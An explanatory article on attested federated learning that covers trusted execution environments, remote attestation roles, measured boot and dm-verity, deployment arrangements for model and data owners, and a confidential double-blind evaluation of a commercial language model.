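# Attested federated learning: how model owners and data owners check that only approved code runs

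## What federated learning exposes and what attestation can prove

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately and cannot or will not pool. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes. Hospitals have used it to train models that outline brain tumours, and companies have used it to train speech recognition on people's phones. Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, lets one party check a hardware-signed statement of the software that another party's computer has loaded. Attested federated learning combines the two because everyone in a federation depends on programs running on somebody else's machines.

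### One round of training

For example, a company (the model owner) might want to improve its model for marking tumours on brain scans. Four hospitals (the data owners) have scans that they are not allowed to hand over. The aggregator, a server that the company rents from a cloud provider, sits between the company and the hospitals. The five parties agree on ten rounds of training.

A round begins when the aggregator sends the model's current weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to all four hospitals. Each hospital runs the company's training code on its own scans, which shifts the weights a little. It then returns its update: either the new weights or their difference from the old ones. The aggregator combines the four updates, most often by an average that counts each hospital in proportion to its data:

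$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{(k)}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{(k)}$ is the set of weights that hospital $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of its scans and $n$ is the total. If the hospitals hold 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 scans, the average multiplies their weights by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averaged model goes back to the hospitals and the next round starts. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor and its Spanish counterpart, describes the same loop, which ends after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough. It calls a federation of a few organisations "cross-silo" and a federation of many phones or wearables "cross-device".

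Over ten rounds, this means forty training runs on machines the company does not control and ten averaging steps that no hospital can watch.

### What each party stands to lose

In federated learning, a hospital runs somebody else's program on its patients' scans. Its staff can review the training code beforehand, but they have to assume that the machine runs the code they reviewed. Parvanov and Shah of Intel point out in an article on securing federations that ordinary computers don't guarantee this. An altered script could copy scans into the outgoing traffic.

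Even unaltered code sends out something derived from the scans. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees a hospital's update tries to work back to the data behind it. The attacker starts from a guessed image $x$, computes the update which that image would have caused, and adjusts the guess until the computed update resembles the real one:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

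The second gradient is the one the hospital sent, computed from its true image $x^*$ and label $y^*$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients. The attacker needs the model's weights $\theta$, which the aggregator already has.

Researchers disagree about how well this works outside the laboratory. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested it on a range of modern image classifiers and three object detectors, and gave the attacker the correct labels. They concluded that reconstructing images is improbable in modern configurations, even when an update comes from a single image. One small detector was vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in a mode that freezes statistics the network would normally recompute from each batch. The study covers only vision and excludes attackers who have a generative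 model of what the private images look like. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), other researchers have been extending the attacks to large batches, text, and leakage that builds up over several rounds. The European Union briefing advises assessing case by case whether updates are anonymous, rather than assuming that they are.

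A regulator's view of this risk has already kept one project from being extended. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose. Valadi and colleagues, who recount the case, add that Sweden's position has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the risks are properly assessed.

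Their own reassuring result assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator may study the updates but does not tamper with the model or the training procedure. A tampering server can extract more. Valadi and colleagues cite work in which clients detect such tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients, but this requires each hospital to check every round. If a hospital could check which program the aggregator had started, it would have better grounds than the operator's word for assuming that the server does not tamper.

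The company's weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, stay in the memory and on the disks of four hospitals for ten rounds, where a dishonest administrator could copy them. The company also depends on the hospitals to train as agreed. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a data owner might not, such as running fewer training rounds to save money, skipping a step that filters the data, or changing the dataset partway through to bias the model. Some deviations are accidents, such as a misconfigured pre-processing step. The company would struggle to notice any of them, because an update is a long list of numbers whichever program produced it. Repeating the training as a check would require the private data, and even then small random differences between runs could lead to a different model.

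Whoever controls the aggregator can also cheat, by leaving one hospital's updates out of the average or by sending different models to different hospitals in order to learn about one of them. The hospitals are also at risk from each other, since a poisoned update from one ends up in the model that all four receive.

### Why contracts and certificates fall short

The five parties can sign a contract that specifies which code will run, on which data, and what happens if someone breaks the agreement. However, NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, the documentation for a widely used federated learning framework, states that organisational agreements cannot guarantee security at runtime or prevent malicious behaviour during training. A contract helps once someone has discovered a breach, but breaches are hard to discover. It also does not bind an intruder who has broken into a hospital's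 server.

Federations also use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and give each participant a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to a name. This keeps outsiders from reading or altering updates in transit, but it does not establish what software runs at either end. Even the strictest certificates for public websites have a similar limit, although their issuers check the holder's legal identity in detail. CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the industry rules for these certificates in effect since August 2026, state that the certificates focus on the subject's identity and "not on the behavior of the Subject". The rules expressly exclude any assurance that the subject is honest or safe to do business with.

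A hospital that connects to the aggregator and sees a valid certificate knows that it has reached the company's server. But if an employee replaces the averaging program with one that stores every hospital's update separately, the server still holds the same key, the certificate is still valid, and the connection looks the same to the hospital.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Administrators can switch it off, but the hardware is designed to keep them from reading or changing what runs inside.

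TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, in what Intel calls an enclave. The program inside cannot call on the operating system directly, so developers must either rewrite it or wrap it in a compatibility layer such as Gramine. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the cloud provider's software. Existing programs can move into such a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with little change, but Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that the parties must then trust much more software. Training also needs graphics processors, and NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips can extend a CVM's protection to the GPU, encrypting the link between the two. Guo and colleagues ran a federation based on NVIDIA's framework in CVMs, with integrity checks on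 the stored data, and lost about five percent of training throughput on a simple image task, a figure they call preliminary.

Intel Labs, which created SGX, helped bring the idea to federated learning. *OpenFL* (Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that the lab began with the University of Pennsylvania. All participants agree beforehand on a plan file that sets out the tasks and the number of rounds. The designers wanted a TEE to stop people from copying the model out of memory or altering the training code as it ran, and to let a remote party confirm that the intended code was running on the intended hardware. OpenFL could run unmodified inside SGX through Graphene, the forerunner of Gramine. Its first large use was a federation of 56 clinical sites working on brain tumours. But the paper leaves instructions for SGX out of scope, and in the basic network it describes,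 the hospitals simply trust the aggregator and authenticate it by certificate.

### From loading the code to accepting the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has since given remote attestation a common vocabulary. In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define roles, known as the RATS architecture, that apply to any hardware. The table applies the main roles to a hospital that wants to check the aggregator.

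| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The cloud machine that runs the aggregator in a TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | Whoever builds and publishes the approved aggregator program |
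| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and a policy | An attestation service, or software at the hospital |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's answer | The hospital |

When the company checks a hospital's machine before sending the model, the hospital's machine is the attester and the company is the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues include use cases for protecting both models and data. A manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes the check, and a holder of health data releases its records on the same condition. One organisation can fill several roles at once.

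Suppose one of the hospitals is about to send its first update. The parties have already approved one build of the aggregator program, and someone has computed its hash to serve as the reference value. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out entirely different if even one byte of the program changes.

The cloud machine loads the program into a TEE, and the hardware hashes what it loads. The result is the measurement. For an SGX enclave it covers the initial contents of the process. In a CVM the hardware may measure only the first piece of software to run, typically a bootloader, and every stage must then measure the next before starting it. A common method folds each new component $c_i$ into a running value with a hash function $H$:

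$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big)$$

The final value depends on every component and their order, and a component that starts later cannot erase the record of an earlier one. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation. NVIDIA warns that if the chain stops before it reaches the application, attestation will not detect changes made to the training code at deployment.

Next the hospital, or the verifier acting for it, sends the aggregator a nonce, which is an unpredictable, single-use number. The TEE requests a report from the hardware containing the measurement, the platform's version and the nonce, and the hardware signs it with an attestation key. This signed report is the evidence, often called a quote by vendors. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) lists its typical contents as a hash of the running code, some additional data, and a signature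 by a key that the TEE's maker endorses. The additional data can include a key for the encrypted connection, and attested TLS relies on this.

The verifier follows the signature's certificate chain back to the maker's root key, a check that a report forged on an ordinary computer fails. The verifier also compares the nonce with the one that was sent, to catch a replayed report, and compares the measurement and the platform version with the reference values and the policy. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a working federated system for agriculture in which the quote covers the virtual machine, its kernel, its boot configuration and the server program. The check compares the quote with a reference hash of the server program, whose source code is open.

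The verifier's result can reach the hospital in two ways, which Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model and the background-check model. In the passport model, the aggregator obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each hospital. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and passes it to the verifier. The scheme that Parvanov and Shah outline for OpenFL follows the passport model. Each node sends its quote to Intel's attestation service at start-up, receives a signed token and publishes it for the others to check. In both models, the hospital applies its own policy to the result before deciding whether to send its update.

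### What a passed check means

A passed check shows that a TEE loaded exactly the bytes the parties approved, that the manufacturer vouches for the TEE's hardware, and that the hardware signed the report after the nonce was sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which uses attestation in a different field, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, on how current the list of reference values is, and on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. An attacker who physically extracts a signing key from the chip can sign a report for any software.

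Attestation can prove that a machine is running the approved program, but not that the program is safe. If the approved aggregator has a bug that writes updates to an unprotected disk, its measurement will still match the reference value, because the bug was already in the code used to compute that value. People have to read the program to decide whether to approve it.

The measurement also records only the software as it loaded, which may be weeks before the hospital asked, and the nonce shows only that the signature was made after the request. In *ExclaveFL*, Guo and colleagues make this their main objection to earlier attested systems. They argue that a claim about the finished model depends on what happened in all the training rounds, and a start-up measurement captures none of that.

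The sources differ on whether attestation covers the training data. Parvanov and Shah include input data in the initial state that attestation proves. Guo and colleagues say that start-up measurements usually leave datasets out, since the data may not be available when the software loads. They can both be right, because a designer can add a hash of the dataset to the measured configuration, as Guo and colleagues do in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*. A hospital that has committed to a dataset in this way cannot swap it between rounds without detection. Guo and colleagues are clear that the hospital can still commit to bad data. For example, the hash would not reveal that a radiologist had labelled half the scans wrongly.

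Finally, the maker vouches for a kind of processor without knowing who uses it. The approved aggregator program would produce a matching measurement even if it ran in a genuine TEE on a stranger's server. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a firm that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The hospital therefore still needs the certificate to know whose server it has reached, and the attestation to know what that server loaded.

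## Deciding who must verify whom, and which machines need protection

In the example so far, only the aggregator runs in a TEE and only the hospitals check anything. This stops whoever operates the server from reading the hospitals' updates, but it doesn't protect the company's weights on the hospitals' computers. A TEE on every machine would protect both sides, but each hospital would then need particular processors and would have to host a machine that its own staff cannot log in to. A federation therefore has to decide which machines to protect, and from whom, before anyone specifies what evidence is acceptable.

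It can protect the aggregator alone, the data owners' training machines alone, or both. Alternatively, the parties can bring the model and the data together in one TEE whose software they have all approved. The table applies these four arrangements to the company and its hospitals.

| Machines in a TEE | Who attests | Who verifies | What the TEE hides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator only | The aggregator | Each hospital | Each hospital's updates, from the company and the cloud provider | The weights and training code, to hospital administrators. The company also cannot tell whether hospitals train as agreed |
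| Hospitals' training machines only | Each hospital's machine | The company | The weights and training code, from hospital administrators | Every update, to whoever runs the aggregator |
| Both | The aggregator and each hospital's machine | Each hospital checks the aggregator, which checks each hospital's machine | Updates and weights during training | The finished model, to whoever receives it |
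| One shared machine | The shared machine | The company and every hospital | The weights, from the hospitals, and the scans, from the company and the other hospitals | The result, to whoever receives it. The scans also leave the hospitals, in encrypted form |

### Protecting only the aggregator

This is the easiest arrangement for data owners, who need software to check the server's evidence but no special hardware. In the agricultural system from *Private Computation Space*, the farms train on Raspberry Pis, small single-board computers, and only the cloud server runs in a TEE. Phones can also take part this way, and those running Google's keyboard check the server's program before they upload anything.

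On the farms, a job starts when a model developer publishes a request naming the model, aggregation method and privacy settings. Each farm's client downloads the request, then obtains a quote from the server and verifies it before training. The farms' own machines do not attest to anything. Even if the quote is valid, the client can refuse the job under the farm's own rules, for example if it has too little data. If it accepts, it trains locally and uploads its weights over an encrypted connection.

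The developers, most of them at Cornell University, have run the system in two places. In New York, they used it for six months at two greenhouses and a field site to train a model that outlines plants in photographs. The plants are genetically engineered to show nitrogen shortage in their leaf colour. In California, ten clients ran for ten months, each using one weather station's records to predict how much water soil and plants would lose the next day. The Californian readings are public, so that deployment tested the system but had no private data to protect.

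To measure how much the TEE slowed each round, the team also ran the server in an ordinary container. The time per round differed by less than 2 percent. With one pass over the plant photographs, a round took about 146 seconds either way. The Raspberry Pi clients make this overhead look small because they train so slowly that the server accounts for very little of each round. Hospitals with fast GPUs could see a larger percentage difference.

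Verifying the server also lets the farms protect their records with less loss of accuracy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about one contributor or, as here, one record, usually by adding noise. Smaller values of its parameter, ε, give stronger protection. Farms that distrust the server must each add noise before uploading, but if they have verified its program, the server can add noise to the combined result instead. In New York, the model's outlines scored 0.85 without noise, where 1 means a perfect overlap with the true outline. They scored 0.71 with noise added at the server at ε = 10, but only 0.55 with noise added on the farms, even with the weaker protection of ε = 100.

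*Private Computation Space* emphasises that the noisy federation's score of 0.71 is 22.4 percent better than the worst site's score alone. However, the best site scored 0.72 alone, so it gained no accuracy from joining. Likewise, the best Californian station's own model explained 86 percent of the variation in water loss, compared with 84 percent for the federation's model with noise.

The developers assume that everyone is honest but curious. They argue that farmers use the model themselves, so a farmer who poisoned the training would make their own predictions worse. That is reasonable for a small group of research farms, but the argument applies only to sabotage. A hospital could copy the company's weights without making its own predictions less accurate, and a TEE at the aggregator would not prevent the copying.

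NVIDIA recommends its Azure deployment of FLARE to partners who are willing to share training code and model architectures but want to keep their data private. In the *Confidential Azure Container Instances Deployment Guide*, the FLARE server runs in a confidential container, a packaged program inside a CVM. Azure verifies the container images before launching them and disables login, and each participant can check the server before sending an update.

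*Private Computation Space* describes FLARE as requiring TEE-capable hardware at every participant, but people have used FLARE without that hardware at every participant. Google Cloud (2025) describes a platform that the company Duality built from FLARE and Google's Confidential Space, a locked-down environment for running containers in TEEs. Hospitals train on their own machines and encrypt their weights, and the aggregator decrypts them only inside the TEE. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute used the platform to train a cancer classifier with two participants, each of whom contributed 100 scanned pathology slides.

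A federation that small has a weakness that the TEE cannot fix. Suppose two participants hold equal amounts of data and the server returns the plain average $w$ after each round. The first participant knows its own weights $w_1$, so it can recover the other's exactly:

$$w_2 = 2w - w_1$$

With four hospitals, three would have to pool their weights to work out the fourth's from the average. Adding noise to the average before it leaves the TEE makes the result inexact, and Duality's platform includes differential privacy as one of its controls.

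### Protecting the model at the data owner's site

The company in the example wants the opposite check, in which each hospital's machine proves what it has loaded before the weights arrive. NVIDIA designed its on-premises version of FLARE for this. According to the *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*, the organisers build a CVM image containing the FLARE application, and each site launches that image. The image disables login and blocks remote access, so a hospital's administrators can start and stop the machine but cannot look inside it.

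Blocking logins to a machine matters as much as encrypting its memory. NVIDIA's *Azure Confidential Virtual Machine Deployment Guide* shows how to put a training client in Microsoft's cloud. The operator creates an administrator account with a password, then logs in to install FLARE. The hardware keeps Microsoft out of that machine, but anyone with the password can still log in. If the hospital holds the password, the company's weights are about as exposed as they would be on an ordinary computer, even though the TEE is genuine.

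The on-premises design also adds a party that everyone has to trust, the key broker. This service releases a decryption key only to a TEE whose evidence satisfies a stated policy, and a hospital's machine cannot start work without the key. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* assumes that the broker is secure and leaves its internal protection out of scope. A hospital that ran the broker could release the key to itself, so the company, or somebody it trusts, has to run it.

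The hospital also gives something up, because its staff cannot see what a machine in their own server room does with patients' scans. NVIDIA responds that the image runs only training code that the parties approved beforehand. This can reassure the hospital only if its staff both take part in the approval and verify the evidence from that machine. NVIDIA divides control similarly in a related design for running finished models on a customer's premises. The model's provider keeps the weights and source code, while the customer decides which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what the logs retain, and both can verify the machine.

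Protecting the hospitals' machines but not the aggregator makes sense only in some federations. Here, the company's aggregator runs on a rented server, so the cloud provider could read the full weights in memory even if the four copies at the hospitals were secure. The company could move the aggregator to its own premises, but it would then see every hospital's individual updates, and the hospitals would have to accept that.

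NVIDIA's on-premises design avoids this choice by locking down the server as well as the clients. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* introduced it as a technical preview, and anyone who wants the scripts that build the image still has to request them from the FLARE team. So far the design runs only on AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs where the work needs them, so a hospital whose servers have Intel processors cannot use it. NVIDIA's roadmap lists support for Intel TDX and for confidential containers under version 2.9.1, targeted for the last quarter of 2026.

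### Checking in both directions

Guo and colleagues describe an arrangement with TEEs on both the clients and the server, so that only attested training code can read the model's weights on a client and only attested aggregation code can read the individual updates. The company receives the trained model but nothing from the intermediate rounds. The parties can also restrict the company's access to the finished model by keeping it in a TEE.

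A hospital exchanges messages with the aggregator but not with the other three hospitals. Their updates still end up in the model it receives, so it needs some assurance that their machines run approved code as well. Guo and colleagues provide this through the aggregator's attestation policy, which lists the measurements that the aggregator will accept from clients. Because the aggregator's attestation covers this policy, a hospital that verifies the aggregator also learns which client programs it admits.

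The same idea causes a problem if both sides use it. Let $m_A$ and $m_C$ be the measurements of the aggregator and the client, and let $P_A$ and $P_C$ be their policies. If each measurement covers the program and its policy, then

$$m_A = H(\text{code}_A,\, P_A), \qquad m_C = H(\text{code}_C,\, P_C)$$

The policy $P_A$ must contain $m_C$, and $P_C$ must contain $m_A$, so nobody can compute either hash first. Guo and colleagues solve this by leaving the client's policy out of the client's measurement. The organisers can then compute $m_C$, write it into $P_A$, compute $m_A$ and give it to the clients.

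This favours the hospitals, who can inspect the aggregator's policy before trusting it with anything. The company loses a little assurance, because a hospital's evidence no longer shows which aggregators its machine would accept. A dishonest hospital could loosen its own policy and have its machine send the trained weights to a server of its choice, unless the approved client code prevents this.

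### Bringing the model and the data to one machine

In the remaining arrangement, the model owner and the data owner each send their secret into a single TEE, which runs code both have approved and releases only the agreed result. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had used this arrangement to evaluate a finished commercial language model, with no training involved.

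Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret because a model trained on them will score too well. If they send the questions through the developer's normal interface, the developer can read them. They could run the test on their own machines, but they would need the model's weights, which developers rarely hand over. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

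Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the code that runs it. The model ran in Google's cloud on a virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100, protected by Intel TDX. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software the parties use to submit and approve code. Two organisations then ran separate evaluations. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

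In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party launches the TEE and gains only the privilege of switching it off. Both parties request a signed hash of the software inside and check it. If their programs must work closely together, they can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test. They then upload the real model, prompts and code. Each party reviews the other's code, and the TEE runs nothing until both have approved. The parties decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

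Reviewing the other side's code is awkward when that code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list contains basic operations from open-source machine-learning libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can reach the network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only listed functions. An evaluator could then approve code without reading all of it, knowing that the hidden parts cannot send the prompts out.

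The pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not limited to the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up.

Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its own staff graded. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report on its model's performance, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and took no payment for the work. The partners published the method but no safety score for the model.

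The technical report supports a weaker claim than the statement in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A TEE is supposed to keep data secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and obtain the same hash, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. There was also Google code that AVERI could not inspect. The set-up makes prompts much less likely to end up in a log or a training set by accident, which was a large part of its purpose, but it gives evaluators less protection against Google reading them deliberately.

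The pilot was also small. Its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fitted on one GPU. Google had released it for general use a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The largest models need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. Their figure of less than 5 percent computing overhead comes from NVIDIA's tests of the H100, not from the pilot. They report that the real bottleneck was agreeing contracts and reviewing code. Still, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used only the old, public GPT-2 model and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins. That computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research.

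Hospitals can use the same arrangement to test medical models. MLCommons launched a platform called MedPerf in 2023 to compare such models across institutions. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MedPerf now also runs in Google's Confidential Space, on machines that combine Intel TDX with H100 GPUs. Before a program can use any patient data, the system proves that approved code is running on the intended hardware. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative is using this system to test brain-tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries. In its validation work, one model was 95 percent accurate at one institution and 63 percent at another. The model's developers would have missed this gap if they had tested it only at the first institution.

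MedPerf evaluates finished models. Agreeing to train in a shared TEE would be harder, because training releases a new model that may retain traces of everyone's data, whereas an evaluation releases answers or scores. All the training data would also have to leave its owners' premises, an objection Guo and colleagues make to centralised training in TEEs. The data owners would have to trust the hardware to protect whole datasets in a remote and possibly hostile place.

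### Choosing an arrangement

Which machines need a TEE depends first on whether the model, the hospitals' updates, or both must stay secret. If the model is public, or the company is willing to share it with the hospitals, a TEE at the aggregator is enough to hide the updates from the server's operator. If the weights are valuable and the hospitals do not mind who sees their updates, the company can protect the training machines with TEEs and run the aggregator itself. If both the model and the updates are secret, the training machines and the aggregator all need TEEs. A shared machine suits a one-off computation, such as a test, on data that the data owners may lawfully send elsewhere.

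It also matters who each asset must be kept secret from. A hospital may want to hide its updates from the company, the cloud provider and the other hospitals. A TEE at the aggregator hides them from the company and the cloud provider. Protection from the other hospitals depends on how many of them take part and whether the approved program adds noise, as the two-participant case showed.

Physical access to each machine also matters, because it allows attacks that software alone does not. A TEE therefore protects best when the people with that access have no interest in what the machine holds. Anthropic and the UK institute ran their 2024 trial on Microsoft's cloud, so neither of them held the hardware, whereas Google held it in the Gemini evaluations. A more suspicious evaluator could ask for a cloud that neither side owns.

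In the running example, the company wants to hide its weights from the hospitals, and the hospitals want to hide their updates from the company. The hospitals are not allowed to hand over their scans, so the parties can't train on a shared machine. The five parties therefore need TEEs at both ends, and the weakest point is the server room at each hospital, where the company's weights sit on hardware that the hospital owns. If the hospitals rented their training machines from a cloud provider, they would have no physical access to the chips, but the scans would have to leave the building.

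NVIDIA allows hybrid setups, in which some sites protect the model and others take part only in secure aggregation. But all four hospitals receive the same weights, so a thief needs only one unprotected copy. The company should let a hospital without the right processors skip model protection only if it would trust that hospital with the model anyway.

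## Approving the code and building an image that can be measured

The company and the four hospitals have decided to use TEEs at both ends. They must agree on the code, package it and calculate its expected measurement before any of their five machines can prove that it runs approved code.

### From reviewed code to a reference value

The steps are similar in most frameworks. In FLARE, NVIDIA's framework, they go roughly like this:

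1. The hospitals' staff read the training code. Parvanov and Shah expect them to check that it does not try to send data out or use it in an unethical or biased way.
2. The developers freeze the code, together with every library it needs, in a container image. A short recipe called a Dockerfile names a base image, installs the libraries and copies in the training code.
3. A build script places the container inside a virtual machine with its own firmware, Linux kernel and start-up files. NVIDIA estimates about 1,000 seconds per machine, so the five machines in the example would take almost an hour and a half.
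4. The builder computes the reference value from the boot files with a tool such as sev-snp-measure, without starting the machine. The number of virtual processors and the processor model also affect the result, according to Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a hosting company's help page. A hospital that gives its machine more processors therefore needs a new reference value.
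5. The builder sends each site its image and sends the reference values to everyone who will check them. NVIDIA stores them with the key broker. The hospitals need their own copy of the aggregator's value, and it should reach them by a route that the aggregator's operator cannot alter.

NVIDIA's example also writes a different identifier into each machine's boot arguments, the settings the kernel receives at startup. The measurement covers these arguments, so each of the four hospitals has its own reference value even if they all run the same training program.

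### Where the measurement stops

On a CVM, the reference value usually doesn't cover the training code that the hospitals approved. According to NVIDIA's architecture document for FLARE, the hardware's chain of trust normally ends at the kernel, the core of the operating system. The hardware measures what the machine loads into memory as it boots, when the training program is still on the disk, so someone could replace the program without changing the measurement.

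By default, AMD's SEV-SNP covers even less. The processor hashes the memory the virtual machine starts with, which includes the firmware but not the kernel the firmware will load. The KVM Forum talk *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* shows how a dishonest host could exploit this. The host supplies a malicious kernel, the processor measures the genuine firmware, and the machine's owner sees the expected measurement and approves the launch. The firmware then loads the malicious kernel.

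The solution in the talk is to add three hashes to the starting memory. They cover the kernel $K$, the boot arguments $A$ and the initial file system $I$, a small bundle of files that the kernel unpacks into memory when it starts. If $F$ is the firmware, the measurement in simplified form becomes

$$m = H\big(F \,\|\, H(K) \,\|\, H(I) \,\|\, H(A)\big)$$

The firmware checks each item against its hash when loading it. *i386/sev*, a change to QEMU, the open-source program that runs these virtual machines, extended the method to SEV-SNP. FLARE turns it on with the setting `kernel-hashes=on`.

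The signed report carries data that the guest supplies, such as a nonce, in a separate field from the measurement. NVIDIA's document mistakenly lists this data among the inputs to this hash. If it were an input, the measurement would change with every nonce and nobody could compute it in advance.

### One altered argument and one altered file

Suppose an administrator at one of the hospitals wants a copy of the company's weights. The hospital's machine cannot start work without the key to its disk, and under NVIDIA's example policy, the key broker releases that key only if the measurement equals one stored value.

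The administrator first tries changing the boot arguments. The approved ones begin with `root=/dev/mapper/crypt_root rw`, and the administrator adds `init=/bin/sh`, which makes Linux open a command prompt instead of its usual first program. The administrator also controls QEMU, so they can choose which hash of the arguments goes into the starting memory, but the disk stays encrypted whichever they choose. If they use the hash of the new arguments, the measurement no longer equals the stored value and the broker withholds the key. If they use the old hash, the measurement is correct, but the firmware detects that the arguments don't match the hash and stops.

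Suppose the company had used the same measured boot but left the disk unencrypted and unmeasured. The administrator attaches the disk to another computer, adds a line to the training script that saves the weights to a log, and starts the machine with the approved arguments. $F$, $K$, $I$ and $A$ are unchanged, so $m$ is also unchanged, and the company sends its weights to a machine that copies them. Sinha (2026) warns in *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud* that cloud providers, who manage their customers' disk images, can also insert software that steals secrets from inside the guest.

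### Extending the measurement to the training program

A Linux feature called dm-verity can reduce a whole disk to one hash. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash $r$ remains. For a disk of four blocks, grouped in pairs:

$$r = H\Big(H\big(H(b_1) \,\|\, H(b_2)\big) \,\|\, H\big(H(b_3) \,\|\, H(b_4)\big)\Big)$$

The builder puts the root hash $r$ in the boot arguments or the initial file system, both of which the hardware now measures. Whenever Linux reads a block, it recomputes the hashes up to the root and rejects the block if the result is not $r$. If the administrator edits the training script, Linux refuses to read it unless the administrator also replaces $r$, which changes the measurement.

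The disk has to be read-only, because any change to it would change $r$. Anyone who has a copy of the disk can read it, so *SNPGuard* (2024), an open-source attestation tool for SEV-SNP, has a separate procedure for disks that hold secrets. That procedure combines encryption with another integrity check.

Meta uses a chain of this kind for a service that summarises people's WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), describes each link. The hardware's measurement covers the initial file system, which checks the main file system against a hash it contains. The main file system contains a program that checks each application container before it runs and adds the result to the attestation. The collaborative learning system in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) also measures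 a container policy, which can forbid anyone from opening a command session inside a container.

FLARE protects the main disk mainly by encrypting it. A small program called InitApp sits in the initial file system, so the measurement covers it. InitApp sends the machine's evidence to the key broker and receives the disk key only if the measurement matches the expected value. An administrator without the key cannot write a working script to the disk, because the machine would decrypt it into meaningless data.

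However, encryption alone has failed in practice. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, disclosed flaws in eight confidential computing systems. Each disk began with a header that stated how to encrypt it, and nothing protected the header from changes. An attacker with access to the disk could make the machine use a cipher that leaves data unencrypted, and then read or alter the contents. The firm lists projects that fixed the problem before publication, after it notified them.

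The table shows what each method detects if the disks are not encrypted.

| What someone alters | Firmware measured (default) | Kernel hashes added | Kernel hashes and a measured dm-verity root hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Measurement changes | Measurement changes | Measurement changes |
| Kernel, initial file system or boot arguments | Nothing changes | Measurement changes | Measurement changes |
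| Training program on the main disk | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Linux refuses to read the altered block |
| Files on another, unprotected drive | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

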